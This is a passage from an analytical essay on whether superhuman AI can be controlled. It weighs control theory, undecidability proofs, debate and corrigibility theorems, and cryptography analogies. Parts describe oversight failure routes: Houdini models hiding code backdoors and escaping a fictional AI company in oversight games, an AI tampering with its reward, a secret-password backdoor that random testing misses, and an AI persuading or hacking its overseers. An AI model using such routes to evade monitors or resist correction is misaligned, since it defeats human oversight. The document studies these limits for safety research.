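| 1% at first, then halving each time | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2%. The chance of ever losing control can't be more than that sum, so people keep control for ever with a probability of at least 98%.

As long as no single p_n is 100 per cent, people have some chance of keeping control for ever if and only if the p_n have a finite sum. The chance of keeping control is never more than e^(−sum), so it falls to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the p_n from some generation onwards add up to less than 1, and people who get that far have some chance of never losing control.

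Endless time alone therefore does not make control impossible. In the second row, the chance of keeping control eventually reaches zero, but it falls below half only after about 10^30 generations, so "for ever" can be a misleading test. Over the hundreds of years that concern Ellen, the size of the chances of failure matters far more than their infinite sum.

None of this shows that the chance of losing control would fall with each generation of AI. In a quantum computer the physical qubits stay the same while engineers add layers of protection, whereas each new generation of AI would be harder to control than the last unless the methods of control improved faster. If the chance of losing control began at 1 per cent and doubled each time, people would have about an 18 per cent chance of keeping control through seven generations. Nobody has measured this chance, p_n, for any system. People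 could stop adding generations, but they would still have to control the last one.

### Faults that plan

Quantum error correction guards against random noise, but a capable AI might look for weak points. When a code that corrects one error is layered three times, using 729 qubits, as few as eight faults can make it fail if two hit each of two small blocks inside each of two larger ones. Random faults almost never fall in that pattern, even though the qubits suffer them constantly. An opponent who could choose where the faults occur would need to corrupt only about 1 per cent of the qubits.

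The proof by Aliferis and colleagues partly covers an adversary, because it assumes that operations fail at random but allows an adversary to choose what the faulty ones do. This coverage depends on the scheme. Their *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* proves a threshold for independent random noise, but not for strongly correlated noise from an adversary.

Computer scientists have proved stronger results about systems with hostile parts. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published "The Byzantine Generals Problem". In it, several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some are traitors, who may send different messages to different people. The loyal generals must all make the same choice, and if the commanding general is loyal, they must follow his order.

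Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says he was told to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

With four generals, the three lieutenants tell each other what order they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant hears the commander's true order from two sources and a false one from at most one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they get the same three reports and make the same choice. Lamport and his colleagues proved that a more elaborate version works for any number of generals if fewer than one third are traitors, and that no method works otherwise.

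The proof holds however intelligent the traitors are, because it covers every message they could send. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a guarantee about a machine cleverer than its designers. But the proof assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that each general knows who sent them, and that he can tell when one is missing. If signatures can't be forged, loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors, but a clever enough traitor might find a way to forge them.

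The proof also assumes that traitors cannot turn loyal generals into traitors. A superhuman AI might persuade or hack the systems meant to outvote it. If those systems shared a flaw, they could fail together, just as one event can affect many of Google's qubits. Agreement is a weaker goal than safety, because loyal generals with a treacherous commander may all agree to attack when they should retreat. Developers who hope to use AI overseers would therefore need evidence that most of the overseers will stay loyal, and a way to tell whether their joint decision is good.

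## What has been proved about controlling a more capable AI

The Byzantine generals theorem limits what even a brilliant traitor can do, but it only concerns agreement. Engineers also have theorems about control itself, which they use to design autopilots and chemical plants. These theorems show what a proof of controllability looks like when someone can write down how the system behaves.

### Controlling a known system

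Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, gave the standard definition in 1960. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Near a steady state, many systems roughly follow the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is the input, A describes how the system moves by itself and B describes how the input pushes it. Kalman's test is to write B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when the resulting table has rank n, which means that n of its columns point in independent directions.

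Suppose somebody tries to balance two brooms upright on one tray. In a much simplified form, their tilts x₁ and x₂ follow

dx₁/dt = ax₁ + u

dx₂/dt = bx₂ + u

where u is the effect of moving the tray, and a and b are the rates at which the brooms fall. B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (a, b), so they point in different directions unless a equals b. A short broom falls faster than a long one, so a skilful enough person could balance one of each. If the brooms are identical, subtracting one equation from the other removes u, and any difference between the tilts keeps growing however the tray moves. The same test therefore gives a possibility proof for some systems and an impossibility result for others. The impossibility holds for every controller, however clever.

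The test doesn't measure how violently the tray would have to move. Kalman's definition is also stricter than people need for an AI, since keeping it within limits doesn't require being able to steer it into every possible state. Yampolskiy lists the existence of uncontrollable systems as evidence that AI control is impossible, but other systems pass the test, and nobody can apply it to a superhuman AI without knowing its A and B.

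W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied control in machines and animals, published a more general limit in 1956, the law of requisite variety. A disturbance arrives, a regulator chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. If no two disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

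With 12 possible disturbances and 3 responses, even the best regulator allows at least 4 different outcomes. It needs 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome. This sounds bad for people in charge of a superhuman AI, which could probably find more ways to cause trouble than they have ways to respond.

The condition about the table matters, though, because one response can sometimes produce the same outcome against many different plans. A bank vault does this against plans to rob it. Switching off a computer works in the same way as long as people can still do it, but Ashby's law doesn't show whether they would be able to.

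Yampolskiy also relies on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control it. But the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and Watt's governor worked well enough without being optimal.

Ashby saw his law as a useful limit rather than a reason to give up. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby compared it to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things such as perpetual motion but proved to be "of the greatest value to engineers and physicists".

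Both Kalman and Ashby assumed a known system. Kalman needed A and B, and Ashby needed a complete table of disturbances, responses and outcomes. Control engineers can allow for some ignorance by proving that a controller works for every A within a range, but they still have to specify the range. AI developers know every number inside their models, but they can't write down how those numbers will make a model behave when it interacts with people and other computers. If the AI rewrites itself, A also changes.

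### Checking whether a program will do harm

An AI is a program, so theorems about all programs apply to it, even if nobody understands how it works. The most important is Turing's 1936 theorem that no checker can always tell whether a program will finish on a given input. Suppose such a checker existed. Somebody could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program runs for ever if the checker predicts that the program it was given would finish, and stops otherwise. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is always right.

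Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever print the word "yes". Properties of a program's text, such as its length, are easy to check.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. It describes a program that runs another program and then harms people. The first program does harm exactly when the second finishes, so anyone who could always predict harm could also solve Turing's problem. Therefore, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm.

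Alfonseca and colleagues extended the argument from arbitrary programs to superhuman AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything would prevent all the harm but fail this definition.

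The public announcement went further than the theorem. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that nobody could tell whether a containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can write particular ones that are easy to check. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

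Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs and rejected them. They thought formal verification suited narrow tasks such as train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so limited. CSER answered that such a machine would not have to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate.

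CSER's logic is stronger, since the theorem does not rule out a superhuman AI that people can check. The practical worry is harder to dismiss, because today's AI agents already write and run programs that nobody approved in advance. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues have softened their claim. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment", and adds after the proof that in the best case people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Even a rate that low, which most people would gladly accept, may not protect them from a hostile AI, because the rate is an average over many programs and the AI would submit the ones that the checker gets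 wrong.

### A gatekeeper that may say no

Linux, the operating system that runs most internet servers, already lets users load small programs into its core only if a checker can first show that they will finish and will use only permitted memory. The checker rejects some harmless programs as a result, and bugs in it have let a few harmful ones through.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows what a gatekeeper of this kind can guarantee. An AI submits programs, which must never "open the safe". The gatekeeper approves a program only if it has a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. If a program opens the safe, anyone who watches it for long enough will see that happen, but no system of certificates can cover every program that never opens it.

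One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742. Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a program that defeats any given set of rules. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable gatekeeper can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rules that fail to cover it.

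A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the time is up. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program, since a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. With a limit of a billion steps, some quite short programs would take about a billion steps to check.

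The gatekeeper can avoid much of this problem by refusing the Goldbach program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and it can be wrong about the rest. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that troublesome cases were rare and came mainly from deliberate design. This is less reassuring for checking the work of a superhuman AI with something to hide than for checking a careless colleague's, because the AI could create such cases deliberately.

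The gatekeeper can also require the AI to supply the certificate, an idea George Necula introduced in 1997 as proof-carrying code. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking each step takes almost none, so a simple checker can hold a far more capable programmer to a rule. The rule must be precise, though. "Never write to this file" is precise enough, but nobody has managed to write "never harm anybody" in a form a machine can check.

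### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy tries to show that all four of his kinds of control fail. He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control, in which the machine obeys orders immediately and literally. If somebody tells the AI "Disobey!", it can follow the order only by not following it, so whatever it does, it fails to obey. He compares the order to the self-referring sentence that Kurt Gödel used to show that mathematics contains statements that can't be proved within it.

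The argument is valid, but it rules out only a machine that obeys every sentence with the form of an order. A soldier could not obey that order either, and officers still command armies. The AI could reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another. People could meanwhile switch it off, so they would still be in control. Designers can avoid the paradox by building a machine that accepts only orders about things in the world, as a lift does through its buttons.

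In arguing against delegated control, Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He replies that these improved people would not be the people now alive, and might want things that people today would hate. He gives the two groups mathematical symbols, but this is a philosophical argument about whose wishes count. It is still a fairly strong objection.

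Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. Yampolskiy says that each trades control against safety without guaranteeing either, but he offers no separate proof. The failure of the extremes does not show that the intermediate kinds of control must fail too. No machine can both obey every order and refuse the malicious ones, but it does not have to do both to be kept within limits.

He also quotes another writer's proof that the "global" control problem has no solution. Even if somebody builds a provably safe AI, somebody else can remove the safeguards and distribute the altered copy. This is correct, and it applies to any possibility proof, because a proof about one system does not stop people from building a different one.

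### The impossibility claims of 2025 and 2026

Recent work deals more directly with neural networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises several of the results. Agarwal showed in 2026 that checking whether a simple feed-forward network has a given alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of tests can't generally certify a system for an unlimited range of inputs.

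Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and that restricted systems may be much easier to check. For example, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in a 2017 paper that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is hard in this sense. In the same paper, they checked several such properties for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. But its networks had only 300 artificial neurons each, far fewer than the largest AI models have.

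Other results concern filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Roughly, a user can hide a request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The result depends on cryptographic assumptions and on this gap in computing power, which is likely whenever developers use a small, inexpensive filter to guard a large model.

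*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) combines limited filters with the assumption that training "preserves support", meaning that every answer the model could give beforehand remains possible afterwards, however unlikely. Even a chance of one in 10^30 matters if somebody can search for the wording that makes the answer likely, though it would hardly matter if users asked questions at random.

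*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) claims that its limits apply to any present or future AI system, including superintelligence, if the system contains undesirable information that people must not be able to extract by prompting. Developers could try to avoid these limits by leaving the information out of the training data, but a superhuman AI might work it out anyway.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses toy models in which an AI maximises some measure of value. Catastrophes remain possible in these models even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about the AI's goals. This doesn't show that catastrophes are likely, and the paper suggests avoiding them by building systems that do not maximise anything. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from a range of good options instead of taking the best one.

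Each of these results covers only a particular kind of system, test or safeguard. None of them proves that control is impossible, because such a proof would have to cover every design people might use to control a superhuman AI.

### How engineers live with an impossible requirement

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published an impossibility result in 1985 about computers that have to agree on something, such as whether a payment went through. All the computers that keep working must reach the same decision, the decision must be one that a computer proposed, and they must reach it eventually. The Byzantine generals could tell when a message was missing, but these computers can't, because a message may take any length of time to arrive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if even one computer might crash, no deterministic method can guarantee all three requirements.

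A crashed computer looks just like a slow one. If the other computers wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to be working and to have decided differently. The proof shows that the computers can start in a position from which either decision is still possible, and that an unlucky order of messages can then keep both possible at every step.

Banks and airlines still depend on systems that reach agreement in this way. Lamport's Paxos method guarantees that no two computers decide differently, but not that they will ever finish. In practice they finish once messages arrive reasonably promptly. Michael Ben-Or had the computers toss coins when they were stuck. If each round has an even chance of ending the deadlock, the chance of still being stuck after 20 rounds is about one in a million, and the chance of being stuck for ever is zero.

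So this impossibility no longer holds when engineers accept an overwhelming probability instead of a guarantee. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) offers five independent impossibility proofs about alignment, which it calls "an airtight case" when taken together. It claims that, under general conditions, any impossibility result proved for perfect safety still holds when a small amount of error is allowed. The consensus theorem shows that this isn't true of impossibility results in general, so the claim depends on what the conditions are and whether real AI systems meet them.

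*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, argues that engineers should read every impossibility result as a design specification. Its example is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. People who design voting systems use the theorem to decide which condition to relax. The thesis admits that an impossibility result would count against this idea if its only lesson were to avoid the problem entirely. Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is such a problem.

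Paxos gives up speed to keep the bank's computers in agreement about who owns the money. A gatekeeper for AI could likewise guarantee that nothing breaks a stated rule, without guaranteeing that every useful program runs. Relaxing the rule about harm instead would be like letting the bank's computers disagree, because it would give up the requirement people can't spare.

### Weaker AIs overseeing stronger ones

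Many developers hope to use AI systems they trust to oversee stronger ones they do not yet trust. If the stronger system passes, it can oversee one that is stronger still, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this works. In four games, they set a language model acting as overseer, the Guard, against another, the Houdini, that tried to get past it.

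They rated every model with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. A Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the Houdini's score in the game minus the Guard's. Each model also had a general score, based on a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They then used the lines to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini whose general score was 400 points higher, allowing for as many intermediate steps as worked best.

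| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate the other players without being identified | Work out, as one of five villagers, who the culprit is | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of the answer it has to defend | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Spot the fault | 10.0% |
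| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

In an evenly balanced game, a gap of 400 points would give the Guard about a 9 per cent chance of winning. Debate has a much higher success rate than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. All the rates fall as the gap grows.

The trends are a little more encouraging than the success rates. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not. In Wargames, greater ability also helped the Guards more than the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdinis more. They got better at writing faults that worked, but not at hiding them.

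Adding steps helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally able opponent. Suppose the total gap in ability is 400 points, skill rises point for point with ability, and the game favours neither side. One step gives the Guard a 9 per cent chance. Two steps of 200 points each give 24 per cent per step, but both have to succeed, so the overall chance is only 6 per cent. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, one step gives 50 per cent and two give 58. Three steps lower the chance to 56 per cent, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

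These are estimates from simple games, not theorems. Engels and colleagues told the models to play a deceiver, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. They calculated the results of the multi-step chains without running any, and assumed that the steps were independent. A real AI company could also use several safeguards at once. But the estimates don't support the assumption that oversight will keep up with ability.

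Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers repeat the process at regular intervals and one failure is permanent. If each round has the same chance p of failure, the number of rounds after which control is as likely lost as kept is

log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

At one round a year, this is about six and a half years if p is 10 per cent and 69 years if p is 1 per cent.

### Proofs about an AI that accepts correction

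Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, comes closer to a possibility proof. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and doesn't try to prevent or provoke a shutdown. Nayebi first proves that an AI that only maximises a single score can't be made reliably corrigible, whatever the score is. Given the chance, such an AI would tamper with its own reward to set it higher than it could ever get without tampering.

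He therefore gives the AI five scores in strict order of priority. They reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In a game with a single round, Nayebi proves that the best strategy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. This is not very surprising, since the first score directly rewards waiting. Measuring truthfulness or irreversible effects in a real system is harder. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure in one round stays proportional to the errors in these measurements.

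Nayebi's theorem for several rounds is much weaker than it sounds, because it gives no useful guarantee about an AI that plans far ahead. Such an AI might accept a small breach now in return for a large gain later. To exclude this, the proof requires the safety margins in one round to outweigh everything that could follow. Under his other conditions, this is possible only if the AI values a reward one round ahead at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The proof's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with every extra round. By the tenth round, it is over a billion times the ratio of the errors to the smallest safety margin. A sharper proof might give a stronger guarantee.

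Nayebi also considers an AI that an attacker has altered. He proves that no program can decide, for every such AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever stop being corrigible. His argument is the same as Alfonseca and colleagues', with misbehaviour in place of harm. He concludes that developers must restrict what kinds of AI they build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response. He considers the first unlikely and recommends the other two.

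If the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, the question becomes decidable, because the checker could in principle try every possible run. Nayebi also claims that the checker can decide it efficiently by random sampling, without revealing private details of the system. That seems too strong, because he counts an AI as safe only if its chance of misbehaving within the limit is exactly zero, and sampling can't establish that. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the AI misbehaves less than about once in a thousand runs. An attacker could make the AI misbehave only when it receives a secret 30-digit password, which no realistic number of random tests would find.

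### What theorems about debate assume

According to the theorems about debate, a weak judge can get correct answers from much stronger AIs. Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a million numbers, and the judge has time to check only one of the numbers. The judge asks each AI for the subtotal of each half. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks that half and asks again. After 20 rounds the dispute is down to a single number, and by checking it the judge will catch an AI that lied about the total, however clever it is.

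Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could reach the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. That class includes problems far beyond the judge, such as working out who wins certain enormous board games. But perfect debaters might need an impossible amount of computing power.

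In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount of work, even against a liar with vastly more computing power. This works when the AIs can break the question into small steps, as in the sum. Many real arguments are harder to divide this cleanly, and a dishonest AI can break up a long, flawed argument so that finding the mistake would take an honest opponent an impractical amount of work.

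Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2025 with prover–estimator debate, in which one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest AI can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the question is stable, which roughly means that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates for the smaller claims. A long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be correct may not meet this condition.

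All these theorems assume that the judge gets the small questions right and that each AI is trying to win, so they do not cover two AIs that cooperate to fool the judge. They show that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that training will produce AIs that use it. Above all, they cover only answers to questions, and an AI that answers honestly in a debate could still take a harmful action that nobody asked it about. Nayebi proves that no oversight method in a large class, which includes these debates, can certify that every possible AI will be safe forever.

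### The two missing proofs

Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that nobody had proved the control problem solvable even in principle. This still seems to be true for realistic superhuman AI. Kalman's test requires a known system, proof-carrying code requires a precise rule, the debate theorems require well-behaved questions, and Nayebi's strongest guarantee covers only a single round.

Nobody has proved indefinite control impossible either. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that such a proof would need to show either that no AI can rewrite itself many times with a known goal while keeping its total chance of failure low, or that nobody can reliably tie an AI's decisions to the results its programmers wanted as the AI's picture of the world changes. The undecidability theorems show neither. They show only that no single method can judge every AI, whereas a developer needs just one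 AI that people can control and good evidence that they can control it.

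## What the cases license for superhuman AI

Neither proof is available, so both sides rely heavily on comparisons with other technologies. The strength of such a comparison depends much more on which features the technologies share than on how many.

### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of why counting similarities fails. Two swans can match in colour and two lines in length, and both kinds of matching obey the same logical rules. But it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

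The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature being inferred, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. She thought, for example, that physicists had to stop treating heat as a flowing fluid once they learned that heat is not conserved. This seems slightly too strict, since Carnot used that analogy to reach a correct limit on the efficiency of engines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

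Paul Bartha's version, from 2010, allows for this. He asks what connects the shared features to the result in the known case, and then whether the same connection could hold in the new one. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, so somebody might guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. The proof about rectangles uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, which is also true of three numbers. If a box has sides a, b and c, the areas ab, bc and ca have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume. So the guess is right because the same step works for boxes, not because squares and cubes are generally alike.

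Some similarities even count against a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars a little more plausible. But Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today and a better place for life.

Perpetual motion fails because of the laws of thermodynamics, which have no known counterpart in AI control. The two goals are alike in that people want the result to last for ever and clever people have promised it, but neither similarity explains why perpetual motion fails. The comparison might still be a reason to look for an impossibility result, which is roughly what Ellen asked for. Benjamin Franklin used an analogy in this modest way in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to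 find out.

LeCun's comparison with earlier engineering does better on Bartha's test, because the histories show how building first led to eventual success. Engineers could try a machine, survive its failures, find the cause and try again, and the machine did not mislead them. Much of this is true of today's chatbots, but it might not be true of a superhuman AI that hid its faults or caused a failure nobody survived.

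### Cryptography and the intelligent opponent

Ciphers, unlike the engines, bridges and aircraft, have opponents who study the design for weaknesses. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares early cryptography to alchemy, the same comparison Rahimi made for machine learning. The early period ended with the work of Claude Shannon in the 1940s and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in the 1970s.

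Ciphers designed without much theory had a poor record. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. People called it indecipherable for about three centuries, until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski broke it in the mid-nineteenth century. Repeated fragments in the coded text reveal the length of the keyword. If the length is five, every fifth letter has the same shift, and the most common letter in each group probably stands for E. Germany's Enigma machine had over 10^20 possible settings, too many to try. Polish and later British codebreakers found ways to rule out most of them without trying them, partly because the machine never encoded a letter as itself.

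Shannon proved that a coded message is perfectly secure if the sender shifts every letter by its own random amount and never reuses those amounts. The coded text QXB is then equally compatible with YES, CAT and any other three letters. No amount of intelligence would help an enemy decode it, because the coded text contains no information about the message except its length. In the 1940s, however, Soviet suppliers issued some pages of random shifts twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read some of the messages.

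The method also needs a key as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes. Modern ciphers have short keys and a weaker guarantee. In 1979 Michael Rabin showed what such a guarantee looks like with a cipher based on a number n, which is the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably break the cipher can also find the primes. With n = 77, the argument runs as follows:

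1. Choose a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77.
2. Give 23 to the codebreaker, who has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder. There are four below 77, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the codebreaker can't tell which one you chose.
3. Half the time the answer is 32 or 45. Subtracting 10 gives 22 or 35. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, and for 35 and 77 it is 7. Either one gives away the secret primes, 7 and 11.

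The cipher is safe if factoring large numbers is hard, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A proof that no fast method can break a cipher of this general type would also settle whether every problem with quickly checkable answers has a quick solution, a question that has been open since 1971. People trust their bank payments to encryption without a possibility proof, relying instead on a few precise assumptions that many capable people have spent decades trying to refute.

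Those assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru took about an hour on an ordinary processor to break SIKE, a cipher that had reached a late round of an American government competition. The break did little harm because hardly anybody was using SIKE yet.

Cryptography also offers the best example of a weak party holding off a much stronger one. Each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of trying every key, so 20 extra bits cancel out a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power. But a cipher protects a message, which does nothing by itself, whereas people want a superhuman AI to act. The protection also assumes that the attacker tries to break the cipher mathematically. Kocher's timing attack bypassed the mathematics, and a superhuman AI might do so by persuading someone to hand over the key.

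According to Koçak and colleagues, one of LeCun's premises is that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to persuade them, and that this assistant will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Spam filters work, but they let some spam through. People can tolerate this because no single message is fatal.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What came first | Theory at the time | Could people recover from failure? | Did small tests predict large systems? | Could an opponent resist or adapt? |
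|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion | Attempts to build it | Objections to particular designs, later an impossibility result | Yes | Each test covered one design | No |
| Steam engines | Engine | Air pressure and measurements of heat | Yes | Partly, since small engines waste more heat | No |
| River boilers | Boiler | A formula for stress | Yes, but thousands died | Partly | No |
| Governors | Governor | None | Usually | Not always, since stronger correction could cause hunting | No |
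| Masonry arches | Arch | Rules of proportion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long metal bridges | Design theory | Good for loads, incomplete for buckling and wind | Yes, for the profession | Often not | No |
| Aeroplanes | Measurements and design theory | No good explanation of lift | Yes, for the designers as a group | Mostly | No |
| First reactor | Design theory | Good, with small errors | Perhaps, at a high cost | Mostly | No |
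| Ignition of the air | Calculation | Strong argument that it would not happen | No | Nobody could test it safely | No |
| Quantum error correction | Possibility proof | Good, with stated assumptions | Yes | So far | No |
| Ciphers | Ciphers | Little at first, later proofs resting on assumptions | Yes, except for secrets already lost | For key length, but not for new attacks | Yes |
| Superhuman AI | Weaker AI systems | Very little about control | Disputed | Unknown | Probably |

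Where building came well before theory, people could recover from failure. This is partly because nobody would have survived to record a failure that killed everyone. In the one case where failure would have been final, physicists did the calculation before the test. Because this is only one case, the argument for doing the same with AI has to rest on reasoning about final failures, not on precedent alone.

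### No proof that control is possible

The lack of a proof that people can control a superhuman AI does not show that control is impossible, though some people infer that it does. In 1995 nobody had proved that a quantum computer could correct its errors faster than it made them, but researchers proved it a year later. Nobody has proved ordinary encryption secure, yet people use it every day. By the same reasoning, control would be possible because nobody has proved it impossible.

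The lack of a proof can still be weak evidence. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that control is possible, and thinks that if it were, researchers would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding a proof by now. Bayes' rule then gives

P(possible, given no proof) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The lack of a proof that superhuman AI can be controlled is weak evidence that control is impossible if researchers were unlikely to have found a proof by now. If we start with a 50 per cent probability that control is possible, and researchers would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding the proof, their failure lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent. If they would have had a 90 per cent chance, as they might for a problem that many people had attacked for centuries with suitable tools, it falls to 9 per cent. Research on AI control is young, and nobody can yet state the problem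 precisely for a real system, so a 10 per cent chance seems closer to the truth. Yampolskiy also gives other arguments, but they have to show impossibility on their own merits.

### Engineering usually came first

LeCun's list does not show that AI developers can do without a theory of control, because it includes only technologies that worked. A fair count of what people tried without a theory would also include perpetual motion, alchemy and centuries of bloodletting. "Almost always" therefore describes successful inventions, and somebody deciding whether to start building does not know whether theirs will be one of them.

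The larger weakness is that learning from failure requires people to survive it. Suppose developers need twenty serious failures to learn how to control superhuman AI, and each is survivable with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of surviving all twenty is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

A fatal failure becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all twenty, people would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving each one.

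The chance of surviving a failure would probably change as AI became more capable. If the chance were 0.999 for each of the first ten failures and 0.9 for each of the next ten, the chance of surviving all twenty would be about 35 per cent, almost the same. But people would very likely survive all of the first ten, and that record would look like good evidence that the method was safe.

LeCun can answer that engineers will need fewer failures, or that fatal ones are far less likely than in this illustration, and he may be right. But his argument then depends on an estimate of how AI systems fail, which the history of turbojets doesn't provide.

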